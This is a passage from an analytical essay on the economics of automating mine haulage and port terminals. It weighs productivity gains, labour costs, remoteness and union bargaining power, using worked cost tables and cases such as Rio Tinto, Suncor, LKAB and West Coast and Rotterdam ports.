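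The same is true of maintenance. iTnews reported that Rio Tinto expected to save $200 million a year by using data to predict when equipment would need repairs. Most of the 900 haul trucks it was collecting data from had drivers. Driverless trucks can also create new maintenance work. A truck that follows exactly the same line on every trip wears ruts into the road, so the Yimin system spreads the trucks' paths across the width of the road.

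Extra trips also help only if the rest of the mine can keep up. Langford, also in Skillings, warns that the bottleneck may move from the trucks to the shovel, the crusher or the roads. At Yimin, five driverless trucks making 35 trips each would keep the shovel busy for about 13 hours a day, so it had time to spare. Ten trucks with drivers would need 260 loads a day, which the shovel could fill in 22 hours. Ten driverless trucks could carry 350, but if the shovel still had an operator and still stopped for two hours a day at shift changes, it could fill only 299. The mine's output would then rise by 15%, even though each truck could carry 35% more.

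### Whether working through breaks is a productivity edge

Miller and Price (2016) argue in *Autonomous Haul System Savings* that the savings from driverless trucks are far too large to come from drivers' wages alone. For example, if drivers account for 10% of load-and-haul costs, a mine that removes all of them and changes nothing else can save at most 10% of those costs, so any saving beyond that must have another source.

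Miller and Price estimated this ceiling with cost models like those companies use in feasibility studies. The big iron ore miners had reported far larger improvements. Miller and Price expect future gains to be larger still, up to a limit set by how many hours a truck can work. They concede that the rising cost of operators may have started the move to driverless trucks, which fits the rival explanation of why companies adopted them.

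Miller and Price's argument depends on drivers' share of haulage costs. Pitts estimates a saving of 10% to 20% of haulage operating costs after paying for new controllers and technicians. If most of that is wages, removing drivers could account for all of Rio Tinto's 13% to 15% saving. Pitts gives little support for the range, but it shows that Rio Tinto's cost figures alone don't prove Miller and Price right. Their conclusion also relies on the gains that companies reported, so it is not independent evidence that those gains are real.

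If the extra hours are real, they fit the definition of a productivity edge, because they are more output from the same truck rather than a cheaper input. But the mine has to add sensors, a communications network and controllers to get them. One way to separate the gain in output from the savings on wages is to ask whether automation would still be profitable if drivers worked for free.

Suppose a mine has 20 manned trucks that each work 6,600 hours a year. Eighteen driverless trucks working 7,300 hours each can do almost the same work, so the mine needs two fewer trucks. KHL's *Epiroc wins order for world’s largest single autonomous mine* reports an order of about A$70 million for converting some of the 96 trucks that Roy Hill then planned to automate. That is at least A$730,000 per truck, or A$13 million for 18 trucks. If the mine saved nothing on drivers' wages, automation would pay for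 itself only if a new truck cost more than about A$6.6 million. Such trucks do cost several million dollars, so needing two fewer might roughly cover the cost of conversion, with little left over.

Even this may overstate the gain, because trucks wear out mostly through use. If a truck lasts for a fixed number of working hours, the 18 driverless trucks will need replacing sooner than the 20 manned ones, and in the long run the mine will buy about as many trucks per tonne as before. It still benefits from having less money tied up in trucks at any one time. The extra hours are worth more to a mine that can sell everything it digs and cannot get more trucks quickly.

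A mine can also keep manned trucks running through breaks by hiring relief drivers, a practice called hot-seating that Miller and Price mention. A driverless mine gets more hours from each truck than a mine without relief drivers, which looks like a productivity gain. Its advantage over a mine with relief drivers is a labour saving, because it gets about the same hours but pays fewer people. If a mine could hire relief drivers but chooses not to, it has presumably decided that the extra hours are worth less than the drivers' pay. The extra hours are therefore partly a productivity gain, but much of their value is a labour saving.

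The simulation by Malykhanov and Vosloo points in the same direction. It compared trucks with and without drivers at the same imaginary mine, allowing for queues, breaks and differences in driving speed. The results are in net present value, which is what the mine's future profits are worth today:

| Trucks | With drivers | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| 100-ton | baseline | +23% |
| 40-ton | −9% | +31% |

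In the simulation, automation raised the value of the mine by 23% with large trucks and by 44% with small ones (from 91% of the baseline to 131%). Small trucks need more drivers for the same tonnage, so this difference suggests that much of the benefit came from saving labour. The evidence isn't conclusive, because automation also reduced congestion among the small trucks. Pronto AI, which sells automation systems, requested the study, and the accuracy of the results depends on the simulation's assumptions about wages, speeds and breakdowns.

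### Manual and semi-autonomous loaders in the same tunnels

The best-controlled comparison comes from underground loaders rather than haul trucks. LKAB, a Swedish iron ore company, uses load-haul-dump machines at its Kiruna mine to scoop up blasted rock, carry it through a tunnel and tip it down a shaft. Some have a driver on board and others are semi-autonomous. The semi-autonomous loaders drive themselves, but an operator in a control room typically helps to fill the bucket.

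Tariq (2024), in *LHD operations in sublevel caving mines*, used only data from places where both types of machine had loaded from the same tunnel and the same blasted section, and dumped into the same shaft. This removes much of the effect of distance and rock type, which can easily distort comparisons between whole mines. The manual loaders carried 0.34 tonnes more per load on average, although the difference varied between parts of the mine.

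Neither manual nor semi-autonomous loaders were consistently faster. *Comparison of cycle times for manual and semi-autonomous load haul dump (LHD)* (Tariq, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) found that manual loaders had shorter cycle times in 57% of the areas and semi-autonomous loaders in 43%. Tariq's doctoral thesis, which covers about 1.4 million loading cycles, reached the same conclusion, according to Luleå University of Technology's *Automation is changing more than just mining machines* (2026). Performance depended on geology and working practices as well as automation.

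These results are strong evidence that automation doesn't necessarily make each cycle faster. But payload and cycle time measure a machine's output only while it is working, and most of the gain from driverless trucks seems to come from working more hours. A semi-autonomous loader with the same cycle time as a manual one could move more rock in a day if it keeps working through shift changes. So the LKAB results are compatible with Rio Tinto's.

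The difference between output per cycle and output per day may also explain why Northparkes, another underground mine, reported such different results. The Australian copper and gold mine switched one section to semi-automated loaders in 2015. Daily productivity per loader rose by 24% and costs per tonne fell by 23%, according to Mining Monthly's *Underground automation leader reaps benefits*. These are company figures, and other things at the mine may have changed at the same time.

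However, automation does not guarantee extra operating hours. An earlier Swedish study, *Production and maintenance performance analysis*, found that a manual loader and a semi-automatic one had similar utilisation, although their output differed. In *Dependability assurance for automatic load haul dump machines*, about 75% of the stops that left loaders idle were related to the operating environment, and only 3.5% to the automation system's infrastructure. This may explain the similar utilisation, since a loader has to wait at a blocked tunnel whether or not it has a driver.

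The earlier study also found that up to a third of the workshop records entered by hand were inconsistent with the production times that the machines had recorded automatically. If a mine's records from before automation are this unreliable, a before-and-after comparison may partly reflect better record-keeping.

### Why company figures may overstate the gain

Rio Tinto's driverless trucks were probably newer than its average manned truck, and newer trucks usually break down less. The company deployed its first converted Komatsu truck only in September 2017, so nearly all of the driverless trucks counted in its 2015 and 2017 figures had probably been automated from the start.

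The driverless trucks may also have had easier work. In 2017 they moved about a quarter of the material at Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, but in early 2018 they made up only about 20% of the trucks there. This implies that each one moved about a third more material than a conventional truck. Both shares are rounded, but the difference is far larger than 700 extra hours would explain. The driverless trucks probably had shorter hauls or larger payloads, or worked at better sites. One of their five sites was Silvergrass, a new mine. Rio Tinto didn't say in its announcement whether it had adjusted its cost comparison for any of this.

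Preparing a mine for driverless trucks can also improve it in other ways. Langford says automation may require good roads, a reliable communications network and changes to the mine plan. Human drivers would go faster on better roads too. If a mine rebuilds its roads and changes its dispatch system when it removes the drivers, a before-and-after comparison attributes all of the improvement to automation. But if the company would not have made those changes without automation, it is reasonable to count them as part of the benefit, as long as their cost counts too.

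Industry-wide productivity figures can't show whether driverless trucks are more productive. *Mining productivity stalls despite advances in automation and AI, says McKinsey* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that productivity is stagnating, and *Innovation slump drags mining productivity down* reports that it fell by half between 1997 and 2023. McKinsey blames deeper pits, longer hauls and poorer ore. Too little equipment is automated for any effect to show up in these figures. At most 4.2% of key mobile equipment was autonomous in late 2025, so even a 20% gain on each of those machines would have raised the average by less than 1%.

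Company-wide costs are similarly hard to interpret, because other changes can hide any effect the trucks have. Nearly all of Rio Tinto's Pilbara trucks are now driverless, but the company's iron ore cost per tonne rose by $0.70 from a year earlier to $25 in the first half of 2026, Argus reported. A stronger Australian dollar added $2.10 and diesel prices added $0.80, but other changes partly offset these increases. With so few manned trucks left, Rio Tinto can also no longer easily compare the two kinds within its own fleet.

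Roy Hill could provide a better test because it converted trucks it already owned. The same trucks worked at the same mine with drivers and then without them, so differences in truck age and model would matter much less. A useful comparison would give each truck's hours, payload and trips before and after conversion, adjust for haul length, and include the cost of the conversion and of the new staff.

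## Labour cost and remoteness as reasons to remove the operator

A company can profit from removing operators without increasing output if it saves more in wages than it spends on automation. At Suncor's labour costs, driverless trucks were probably profitable on wage savings alone, but at a fifth of those costs they probably also had to haul much more rock. Remoteness makes labour more expensive, but by itself it is a reason to move operators to a city rather than to remove them.

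### The adoption condition

Take one truck or crane over one year. Let *w* be the yearly cost of employing one operator and *n* the number of operators the machine needs. Let *q* be the extra output after automation, in tonnes or containers, and *v* what each extra unit is worth once the company has paid its other costs. Automation adds a yearly cost *k* for equipment and the network, and *s* for support staff. It raises profit if

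*wn* + *vq* > *k* + *s*

If output stays the same, *q* is zero and the wages saved must cover the new costs on their own. If output falls, *q* is negative and the wages saved must cover the lost output too. For example, a terminal that saves $5 million a year in wages and spends $3 million a year on automation can lose up to $2 million of output a year without being worse off. A terminal company may therefore have good reason to accept slower cranes.

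Some of the new costs are easy to overlook. *Mine Planning and Selection of Autonomous Trucks* (Price, Cornelius and colleagues, 2020) lists software licences, network upkeep, training, more frequent road maintenance and control room staff. Haul roads must also be about 15% wider, and a mine typically takes around a year to bring the trucks up to full use.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough for firms to adopt. It displaces workers but saves so little that it hardly makes the economy richer. Whether a technology is so-so depends on how close it is to breaking even, so the same truck can be so-so at one wage and very profitable at another. Bloomberg's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025) gives self-checkout kiosks and automated phone menus as examples. According to the essay, Acemoglu worries more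 about so-so automation than about AI that takes over everyone's jobs, because AI that capable would at least make the economy far more productive.

### A driverless truck at two wages

In 2018 a Caterpillar manager quoted by Price and colleagues put staffing at about 4.5 people for a manned truck and under 0.8 for an autonomous one. A manned truck needs so many people because it runs day and night. Brundrett's 2014 MBA project on driverless trucks assumes 12-hour shifts and two weeks on site followed by two weeks off, which requires four drivers per truck, plus 5% to cover holidays and absences.

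Suncor told investors in 2015 that the people its driverless trucks would replace cost an average of $200,000 each. Together with Brundrett's equipment costs, this is enough for a rough calculation:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People per manned truck | 4.5 | Caterpillar |
| People per driverless truck | 0.8 | Caterpillar, upper limit |
| Yearly cost per person, high | $200,000 | Suncor |
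| Yearly cost per person, low | $40,000 | assumed, a fifth of Suncor's |
| Extra price of a driverless truck | $1 million | estimate used by Brundrett |
| Network and set-up, per truck | $960,000 | assumed by Brundrett: $6.69 million for seven trucks |
| Working life and interest rate | 7 years, 10% | assumed by Brundrett |
| Change in output, fuel and maintenance | none | assumed |
| Pay of support staff | same as drivers | assumed |

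Automation thus adds $1.96 million per truck. Spread over seven years at 10% interest, that is about $402,000 a year.

| Per truck per year | At $200,000 per person | At $40,000 per person |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, manned truck | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| Labour, driverless truck | $160,000 | $32,000 |
| Labour saved | $740,000 | $148,000 |
| Added equipment and network | $402,000 | $402,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$338,000 | −$254,000 |

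At the high wage, the company gains $338,000 a year from each truck without hauling an extra tonne, but at the low wage it loses $254,000. It breaks even at about $109,000 per person, where 3.7 people cost as much as the equipment. Suncor's figure is presumably in Canadian dollars and Brundrett's are in US dollars, but $200,000 Canadian was worth about US$160,000 in 2015, still well above the break-even wage.

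The flip point depends heavily on how much work the driverless truck does. Suppose the mine always moves the same tonnage and buys more or fewer trucks to do so, with a manned truck costing $4 million, as Brundrett estimates:

| Manned trucks that one driverless truck replaces | Flip point, cost per person | Pays at $200,000? | Pays at $40,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $149,000 | yes | no |
| 1 | $109,000 | yes | no |
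| 1.1 | $77,000 | yes | no |
| 1.29 (seven replace nine) | $33,000 | yes | yes |

Automation pays where labour is expensive, even if each driverless truck does 10% less work than a manned one, but where labour is cheap, a 10% gain isn't enough to justify it. The decision therefore depends more on wages when the productivity gain is smaller.

The assumption that seven driverless trucks can replace nine manned ones has weak support. Price and colleagues cite Brundrett for it, and say a related 21% gain comes from actual autonomous truck data. But Brundrett took the ratio from Parreira's *An interactive simulation model to compare an autonomous haulage truck system*, which simulated the driverless trucks and checked its model of the manned ones against four days of records from one mine. The gain of around 10% from longer working hours is better supported.

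Brundrett reports that truck drivers usually earned $130,000 to $150,000 a year in the Pilbara, $60,000 to $70,000 at giant Chilean mines, and $30,000 or less in Peru. With the 10% gain, automation would clearly pay in the Pilbara, probably not in Peru, and perhaps in Chile if the fleet were large. Brundrett assumes that each further group of seven trucks adds only half as much set-up cost as the first, which lowers the break-even salary to about $58,000 for a fleet of 35. Brundrett also estimates that automation would save about $108,000 a year in fuel for each manned truck replaced. With no change in output, that saving would lower the break-even salary from $109,000 to about $80,000, though licence fees and extra road work would raise it again.

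Komatsu nevertheless made its first commercial deployment in Chile, with only 11 trucks. On these numbers the decision was close, so Codelco may have expected other benefits or paid less than the full price.

Nobody outside the industry can check the point at which automation starts to pay against real accounts. Brad Terhune says in Costmine's *Automation in Mining* (2024) that even people inside the industry don't yet know how large or costly an operation has to be to reach that point, because so much of the information is proprietary.

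### What companies expected to save

Suncor was unusually open about wages. In 2015 its chief financial officer told investors that driverless trucks would take 800 people off its site. At $200,000 each, that is $160 million a year. When the company announced the full programme in January 2018, its chief operating officer expected to eliminate about 500 roles and add about 100, according to The Canadian Press' *Suncor Energy says driverless trucks will eliminate a net 400 positions* (2018). At the same cost per person, a net loss of 400 jobs would save $80 million a year.

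The 2015 figure may have left out new support jobs or assumed a larger fleet, but the 100 new roles explain only a quarter of the difference. Suncor planned more than 150 trucks, so it expected to save at most 2.7 people per truck, compared with the 3.7 that Caterpillar's figures imply. In the calculation above, saving only 2.7 people per truck raises the flip point from $109,000 to about $150,000. That is just below Suncor's US$160,000, although a fleet of 150 would have much lower set-up costs per truck.

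The 2015 statement is good evidence that Suncor's managers had payroll in mind, but it was made to investors, the audience most likely to welcome a smaller payroll. More recently, in Innovating Canada, the company's chief executive said the technology made Suncor a better operator, and mentioned safety, reliability and efficiency. These reasons are compatible with saving on wages, and a company has little to gain from telling the public about job cuts.

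High wages can make a company want driverless trucks long before the trucks can do the work. Suncor planned to have 150 driverless trucks in about six years, but its Base Plant had 91 at the end of 2024, nearly seven years later. Innovating Canada attributes the later growth partly to improvements that let the trucks work on more kinds of road and in all seasons.

Researchers in Australia expected labour savings from the start. Bellamy and Pravica (2011), in *Assessing the impact of driverless haul trucks in Australian surface mining*, begin with mining companies' need to offset rising labour costs. They expected automation to save wages and the other costs of employing people, and to add productive hours. Lower costs might also make some unprofitable mines worth running again.

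Bellamy and Pravica expected fully automated haulage to cut the workforce at BHP's Mount Keith nickel mine by 75%, according to *Autonomous and remote operation technologies in Australian mining* (McNab and Garcia-Vasquez, 2011). That estimate now looks far too high. Industry representatives told McNab and Garcia-Vasquez to expect cuts of 30% to 40% at mines that automated on a large scale.

Truck drivers are a large group at a mine, but most people there do other work. Rio Tinto's Greater Nammuldi mine had about 400 people on site and 50 driverless trucks. If each truck had needed one driver at a time, there would have been 50 more people, so removing the drivers cut the number on site by 11%. If the 400 included the off-duty shift, the mine would have needed about 100 drivers on site, and the cut was 20%.

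In 2018, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated how much of the saving from automating an average Australian surface coal mine would come from labour (quoted in Roker, *Aussie coal producers dabbling further in automation*). It assumed that automation would improve labour productivity and truck haulage costs, excluding diesel, by 15% or 20%. Cash costs would fall by 10% to US$25.44 per tonne in the first case, and by 12% to US$24.66 in the second. Labour made up about a third of the mine's costs but more than 60% of the saving. If the mine neither reduced labour nor increased output, it would save only about US$1 per tonne, compared with US$2.69 in the 15% case.

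The 60% figure depends on the assumption that labour productivity rises as much as truck productivity, so it isn't evidence for that assumption. Job cuts also don't account for all of the 60%, because labour cost per tonne falls when the same workforce produces more.

For iron ore, Wood Mackenzie estimated productivity gains of 15% to 20%, but no real difference in net present value between automated and other sites, because the equipment cost as much as it saved. If that is right, driverless trucks were a so-so technology in the industry that adopted them most eagerly, and projects needed both labour savings and extra output to break even. Rio Tinto may have done better. International Mining's *Rio Tinto commissioned report highlights automation benefits* describes a study by the consultancy BAEconomics which concluded that the benefits of mining automation could far outweigh its costs,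 though Rio Tinto paid for the study.

Companies can save labour without dismissing people. Haslam McKenzie (2023), in *Autonomous mining transforming the labour force*, argues that automation had a negligible net effect on employment in Australian mining, because companies were growing and short of workers, and usually moved drivers into other roles. Census data also show little change in the population of mining towns. This is evidence against the more alarming forecasts of job losses, but labour cost could still have been a motive, because a company that moves a driver into a vacant job saves the salary of a new hire.

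### Remote sites and remote drivers

Remoteness raises the cost of each worker. The company pays for flights, a camp and catering, and usually a higher salary to make up for weeks away from home. Brundrett points out that a mine with fewer drivers also needs fewer people to feed and house them. A company can avoid these costs by moving the drivers off site, as Rio Tinto did with the operator of its rock breaker.

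Suppose a driver in Perth steers each truck using cameras, and each truck still needs 4.5 people over the year. Assume $80,000 of the $200,000 cost per person comes from working at a remote site, so the same person costs $120,000 in Perth. Assume also that the support staff for a driverless truck all stay at the mine.

| | People at the mine | People in Perth | Labour cost per year | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
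| Driver in the cab | 4.5 | 0 | $900,000 | – |
| Driver in Perth | 0 | 4.5 | $540,000 | $360,000 |
| Driverless truck | 0.8 | 0 | $160,000 | $740,000 |

Moving the drivers to Perth eliminates all the extra cost of remoteness. Autonomy saves another $380,000, nearly all of it ordinary city wages. If remote-driving equipment also cost $402,000 a year (another assumption), the remotely driven truck would lose $42,000 a year, while the driverless truck would gain $338,000. The remote-driving equipment might well cost less, since it doesn't need software that can drive, but every truck would need a fast and reliable video link.

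Remote driving could also provide much of what companies like about driverless trucks. Drivers would work at desks, so they couldn't be hurt in the cab, and they could hand over to a colleague in seconds. The trucks could then keep working through shift changes and breaks, although the company would have to pay for relief drivers. The main additional benefit of autonomy is that the company no longer pays a driver for every truck.

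Mines may have chosen autonomy over remote driving because remote driving worked badly, so the choice does not show that they wanted to save on wages. A driver 1,500 km away sees the road through a camera, with a delay, and cannot feel the truck slide. Remote control therefore suits a stationary rock breaker much better than a 300-tonne truck moving at 40 km/h. An autonomous truck makes its own driving decisions and can stop by itself if it loses the connection.

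Suncor is a clearer case. Unlike Rio Tinto, it would initially run the trucks from control rooms at each mine, its chief operating officer said, so it still had to bring its controllers to northern Alberta. It expected to save money because it needed fewer people there, and the high cost per person increased the saving from each job it eliminated.

Discussions of mining automation often conflate remote control with autonomy. A policy brief from the Johnson Shoyama Graduate School of Public Policy noted that the media had struggled to tell remote-controlled trucks from autonomous ones. When a company automates its trucks and opens a city control centre at the same time, some of the saving on flights and camps comes from the control centre and would have been possible without autonomy.

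Remote driving solves the problem of distance better than it solves a shortage of drivers. An office in Perth can recruit from a whole city, including people who would never fly to a mine for two weeks at a time, but one-to-one remote driving would still require 4.5 drivers per truck. If a company can't fill those jobs at any reasonable wage, some trucks stand idle, and removing the driver increases output as well as cutting costs. Haslam McKenzie lists the labour shortage among the reasons mining companies moved toward automation. A shortage is therefore a better reason for autonomy than distance, though the two often occur together.

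Ports have a milder version of the problem. The managing director of Maasvlakte II in Rotterdam said that the terminal had trouble attracting staff partly because it is some 40 km from the city centre, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *‘Robots don’t pay taxes’*. He added that other employers don't demand weekend work and may let people work at home. A union negotiator replied that the terminal is hard to reach by public transport or bicycle. If the union is right, a bus service would be a much cheaper remedy than automation. The managing director made this complaint roughly ten years after the terminal opened with automated equipment, so it is better evidence about the terminal's plans to expand than about why the company first automated.

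### Cases that wages do not explain

If labour cost were the main reason for automation, Chinese ports should have been among the last to automate. At the hypothetical terminal with five quay cranes, automation replaced 30 people per shift with $900 an hour of extra equipment. Even if the cranes kept their speed, automation would save money only if the wage exceeded $30 an hour. At an assumed wage of $12, the terminal would save $360 an hour in labour. To break even, the extra equipment would have to cost 60% less, or the terminal would have to gain another $540 an hour from extra output, steadier work or subsidies.

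Worker turnover might explain the decision, because a company that keeps replacing its operators also has to pay to train them. If an operator trains for six months on full pay and then leaves after two years of work, training adds 25% to the cost of each working year, which raises the hourly cost of an operator from $12 to $15. The saving becomes $450 an hour, still only half of what the equipment costs. Turnover could matter more if cranes stood idle for lack of trained operators, but otherwise it would have to be very high to explain the decision.

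Automated terminals in Pacific Asia do seem to have saved on labour. A 2022 report by Knatz and colleagues compared the reasons that 32 automated terminals gave for automating with the benefits they later saw. Labour savings were slightly better than expected in Pacific Asia and slightly worse than expected in Europe and the United States. However, the differences were marginal, Pacific Asia includes countries with much higher wages than China, and a terminal that expected little from labour savings could exceed its expectations without saving much.

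Mining now has the same puzzle, since about two-thirds of the world's autonomous haul trucks are in China. Cheaper equipment could explain it, because equipment prices matter as much as wages in the adoption condition. In the truck example, a system costing about a third as much per truck would pay for itself at a labour cost of $40,000 per person, with no extra output. This explanation depends on whether Chinese systems are that cheap.

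Rotterdam and Antwerp have automated to very different degrees, and their wages are too similar to explain why. Harbi, in a thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes the ports as close rivals of about the same size, with the same access to technology and the same labour and capital costs. Yet their levels of automation have differed for three decades. If labour and equipment cost the same in both ports, the difference has to come from something else, such as how many workers automation would replace, how it would affect output, or whether the terminal can introduce it at all.

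One possible explanation is how a port hires its workers. Hansa reported that the International Transport Forum found that labour pools let terminals adjust staffing to cargo volume, and that automated terminals cope less well with peaks. Antwerp's terminals hire dockworkers from such a pool. A terminal that pays for workers only when a ship is in port saves less by replacing them with machines that cost the same every day. The yearly saving can therefore differ between the two ports even if the hourly wage is the same. However, the Forum's finding was general, and it did not offer it as an explanation for Antwerp.

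The availability of new land may also explain why some ports automated. Rotterdam built new terminals on land reclaimed from the sea, where a company could install automated equipment without disrupting an existing operation. Converting a busy terminal is slower and riskier, as Hamburg's experience showed.

Even Rotterdam, where wages are high, has not automated all its container transport. The port uses driverless vehicles inside its terminals. Freight News reported that it also wanted an automated system for moving containers between terminals, but decided against it because of the cost and financial risk.

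## Bargaining power as a reason to remove the operator

Workers who can halt an expensive operation can often win more than the ordinary wage, which gives their employer an extra reason to replace them. This was probably one motive for automating ports. But a strong union can also block automation or make it more expensive, so the ports with the strongest unions don't always automate the most. Bargaining power explains little of why mines adopted driverless trucks, although it may have contributed to their adoption of driverless trains.

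### How a small group can win high pay

In November 2026, about 250 security guards came close to shutting down much of the Los Angeles and Long Beach port complex, the busiest container port complex in the United States. The guards belong to Local 26 of the ILWU, the West Coast dockworkers' union, and make up about 2% of the union's workforce there (Schuler, 2026, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*). But thousands of dockworkers on other contracts might have refused to cross their picket lines. Employers said the six terminals in the dispute handle about 85% of Long Beach's cargo and 33% of Los Angeles's. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 21 November, subject to a vote by the guards (Reuters, 2026, *Southern California port employers, watchmen union reach tentative deal*).

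Meeting the demands of a group like this costs far less than a long strike. If each guard won a raise of $20,000 a year, the terminals would pay an extra $5 million a year. If a shutdown cost them $5 million a day (an assumed figure), one day of a strike would cost as much as a year of the raise. The same raise for everyone the union represents at the two ports, about 12,500 people, would cost $250 million a year, as much as a 50-day strike.

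Crane operators have similar leverage, because a ship can't unload without them. An owner who replaces them saves their ordinary wages, any extra pay they have won, and part of the expected cost of strikes. Some of that cost remains because other groups can still stop the terminal. Automated cranes would not have weakened the guards, who control the gates. Automation can even give the remaining workers more leverage. For example, if an automated yard depends on ten technicians, they can shut it down.

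### Labour rent and what happens when firms automate it away

*Labour rent* is the part of a wage above what the worker could earn in the next best job. Its sources include bargaining, licensing rules, social norms and employers who pay more to get better work. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) do not count extra pay for danger, unpleasant conditions or specialised skills as rent. A dockworker who earns $54 an hour and could earn $40 in equally skilled and pleasant work has a rent of $14 an hour, or 35% of the lower wage.

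In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a job pays *w* × *μ*, where *w* is the base wage and *μ* is 1 or more. The dockworker's *μ* is 1.35. If a worker produces *ψ* units an hour, each unit costs the firm *wμ*/*ψ* in labour, and the firm automates when a machine can make the unit for less. More machines meet this condition when *μ* is higher, so firms automate high-rent jobs (those with a high *μ*) more often, even if inventors are equally likely to come up with machines for low-rent ones.

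A firm can profit from this while total output falls. Suppose the dockworker loses the job and takes the $40 one:

| Cost of a machine that replaces an hour of work | Employer's gain | Worker's loss | Change in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $4 | $14 | −$10 |
| $37 | $17 | $14 | +$3 |

The $50 machine uses $50 of resources to free up labour worth only $40 elsewhere. The employer still buys the machine because the labour was costing $54. The $37 machine raises total output, but the worker's loss offsets 82% of the employer's gain.

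Eliminating overpaid jobs can make an economy less productive. An employer who has to pay $54 an hour hires people only as long as each one adds at least $54 of output, so too few people do this work to begin with. Moving one of them to a job that adds $40 makes the problem worse.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016, automation in the United States pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than they could earn elsewhere. The cost savings alone would have raised total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) by 3%. The loss of these pay premiums, which economists call rents, offset 60% to 90% of that, leaving a gain of 0.3% to 1.3% over the 36 years. They also attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between demographic groups to automation, and about a fifth of that 52% to lost rents.

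Rents can't be observed directly, so the study infers them from wages and quit rates. Among workers with similar backgrounds, automation reduced wages most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as one would expect if firms had eliminated the better-paid jobs open to those workers. Groups exposed to automation also moved out of the kinds of job with low quit rates, which suggests they lost rents, because people seldom quit jobs that pay them.

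These estimates cover rents from every source across the whole US economy, so they don't measure rents on the docks. The model may also fit ports poorly. Acemoglu and Restrepo take rents as fixed and note that their result doesn't hold if firms and workers bargain efficiently over employment as well as pay. Dockworkers' contracts often do cover staffing. If a union makes a terminal keep more people than it needs, the last of them adds less than the wage, so the economy loses less by removing that person than the model implies. Automation that prevents a strike may also save real output. And the firm in the model decides alone whether to automate, but a terminal with a strong union usually has to negotiate.

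### A strong union raises both the gain and the price

Under the adoption condition, automation pays if the savings exceed the added costs. Rents and expected strikes increase the savings, while buyouts and job guarantees increase the costs.

Suppose a terminal can replace 100 dockworkers with equipment that costs an extra $9 million a year and leaves output unchanged. Each worker could earn $80,000 a year elsewhere, but a union has raised their pay to $120,000. The union also calls a strike every five years that costs the terminal $10 million, or $2 million a year on average. Automation would halve the cost of strikes. In return for accepting the machines, the union might demand a buyout of $200,000 per worker, which comes to about $3.3 million a year when spread over ten years at 10% interest, or it might demand that the terminal keep 40 of the 100 jobs at full pay.

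| $ million per year | No union | Union with no say over automation | Union that wins buyouts | Union that wins 40 guaranteed jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary wages saved | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Labour rent saved | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Strikes avoided | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Added equipment | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| Buyouts or guaranteed jobs | 0 | 0 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Owner's gain or loss | −1.0 | +4.0 | +0.7 | −0.8 |

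Without a union, the owner has no reason to automate. The owner has the most reason to automate when the union can raise pay but can't influence that decision. If the owner has to guarantee 40 jobs, automation loses money again, because the owner can afford to guarantee at most 33. So we shouldn't expect automation simply to increase with union strength.

A guarantee may only postpone automation, because workers retire. If the terminal doesn't have to replace those who leave, the 40 jobs gradually disappear, and the project eventually becomes profitable. A union that wants to last may therefore care more about who gets the new jobs than about the size of the buyouts.

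### Disputes and contracts

An employer can also try to escape a union's bargaining power by replacing its members with other workers instead of machines. Patrick Stevedores, an Australian cargo-handling company, tried this in 1998. *Union Strategy and the 1998 Waterfront Dispute* (Bramble) reports that the dispute lasted four months and put 1,400 jobs at stake. In the settlement, the Maritime Union of Australia kept its right to represent the workers but accepted the loss of 428 full-time jobs, about 30% of the total. *MUA members vote for deal* (Vassilopoulos, 1998) adds that Patrick also outsourced 200 jobs, tied pay to productivity targets and gained more control over shifts.

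The two sides disagreed about the motive. Patrick wanted to raise productivity through redundancies, less overtime and more casual hiring. Australia's union federation, the ACTU, replied in *The MUA Dispute* (1998) that the dispute had always been about breaking the union, not productivity. Both could be partly right, since weakening the union was a way to get the changes the company wanted. Outsiders also affected Patrick's costs. The federal government offered to fund some of the redundancies if the union accepted reform, according to Business News, but ACCC's *waterfront dispute case settled* records that Patrick had to provide up to A$7.5 million for small businesses harmed by boycotts during the dispute.

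Patrick later introduced driverless straddle carriers in Brisbane and Sydney. The order of events doesn't establish that the company did this to continue the same conflict. It had already cut jobs and taken control of the rosters, so it had less to gain from replacing its drivers than before.

*West Coast Port Employers Laud Automation Ahead of Labor Talks* (Saraiva, 2022) reports that US West Coast port employers' 2008 contract with the ILWU allowed fully mechanised and robotic terminals. In return, according to Knatz and colleagues, displaced workers got training and the union gained the right to maintain and repair the automated equipment. A later version of the contract states that robotics and other technologies "will replace a certain number of equipment operators". The union thus gave up some operators' jobs but kept its ability to stop an automated terminal. The deal might have suited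 employers who mainly wanted a smaller payroll, but it would have been a poor one for those who automated mainly to avoid strikes.

Even with this right in the contract, automation met resistance. In 2019 APM Terminals set out to automate 100 acres of Pier 400 in Los Angeles, and the plan caused far more controversy than the area's two existing automated terminals. One reason was that it converted land where dockworkers already handled containers, whereas the TraPac terminal had automated new land. The Long Beach Container Terminal had also worked closely with the union during development. A California legislator responded to the plan with a bill to move control of such projects from local port boards to a state commission. The bill failed, but in 2020 the legislature passed a milder law that set up talks on how to soften the effects of automation. Congress also barred some federal port grants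 from paying for automation that causes a net loss of jobs. A union with political allies can therefore make automation harder even after it has given up the right to object in its contract.

Employers and the union still describe the results differently. The head of the employers' association, Jim McKenna, called automation the key to long-term competitiveness and told Saraiva, "If we do nothing, we're done." Frank Ponce de Leon, a union official, replied that automation had destroyed dockworkers' jobs. The director of the Port of Long Beach thought keeping the ports open around the clock mattered more than automation.

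In Rotterdam, workers fought over the remote control of cranes as well as the loss of operators' jobs. APM Terminals planned to run the quay cranes at its new Maasvlakte II terminal from a control room. Knatz and colleagues write that the company wanted to reduce human error and serve very large ships more reliably. The unions feared job losses and lower wages as remote operators replaced crane drivers. After several weeks of industrial action in 2013, the two sides reached a compromise that let the terminal open.

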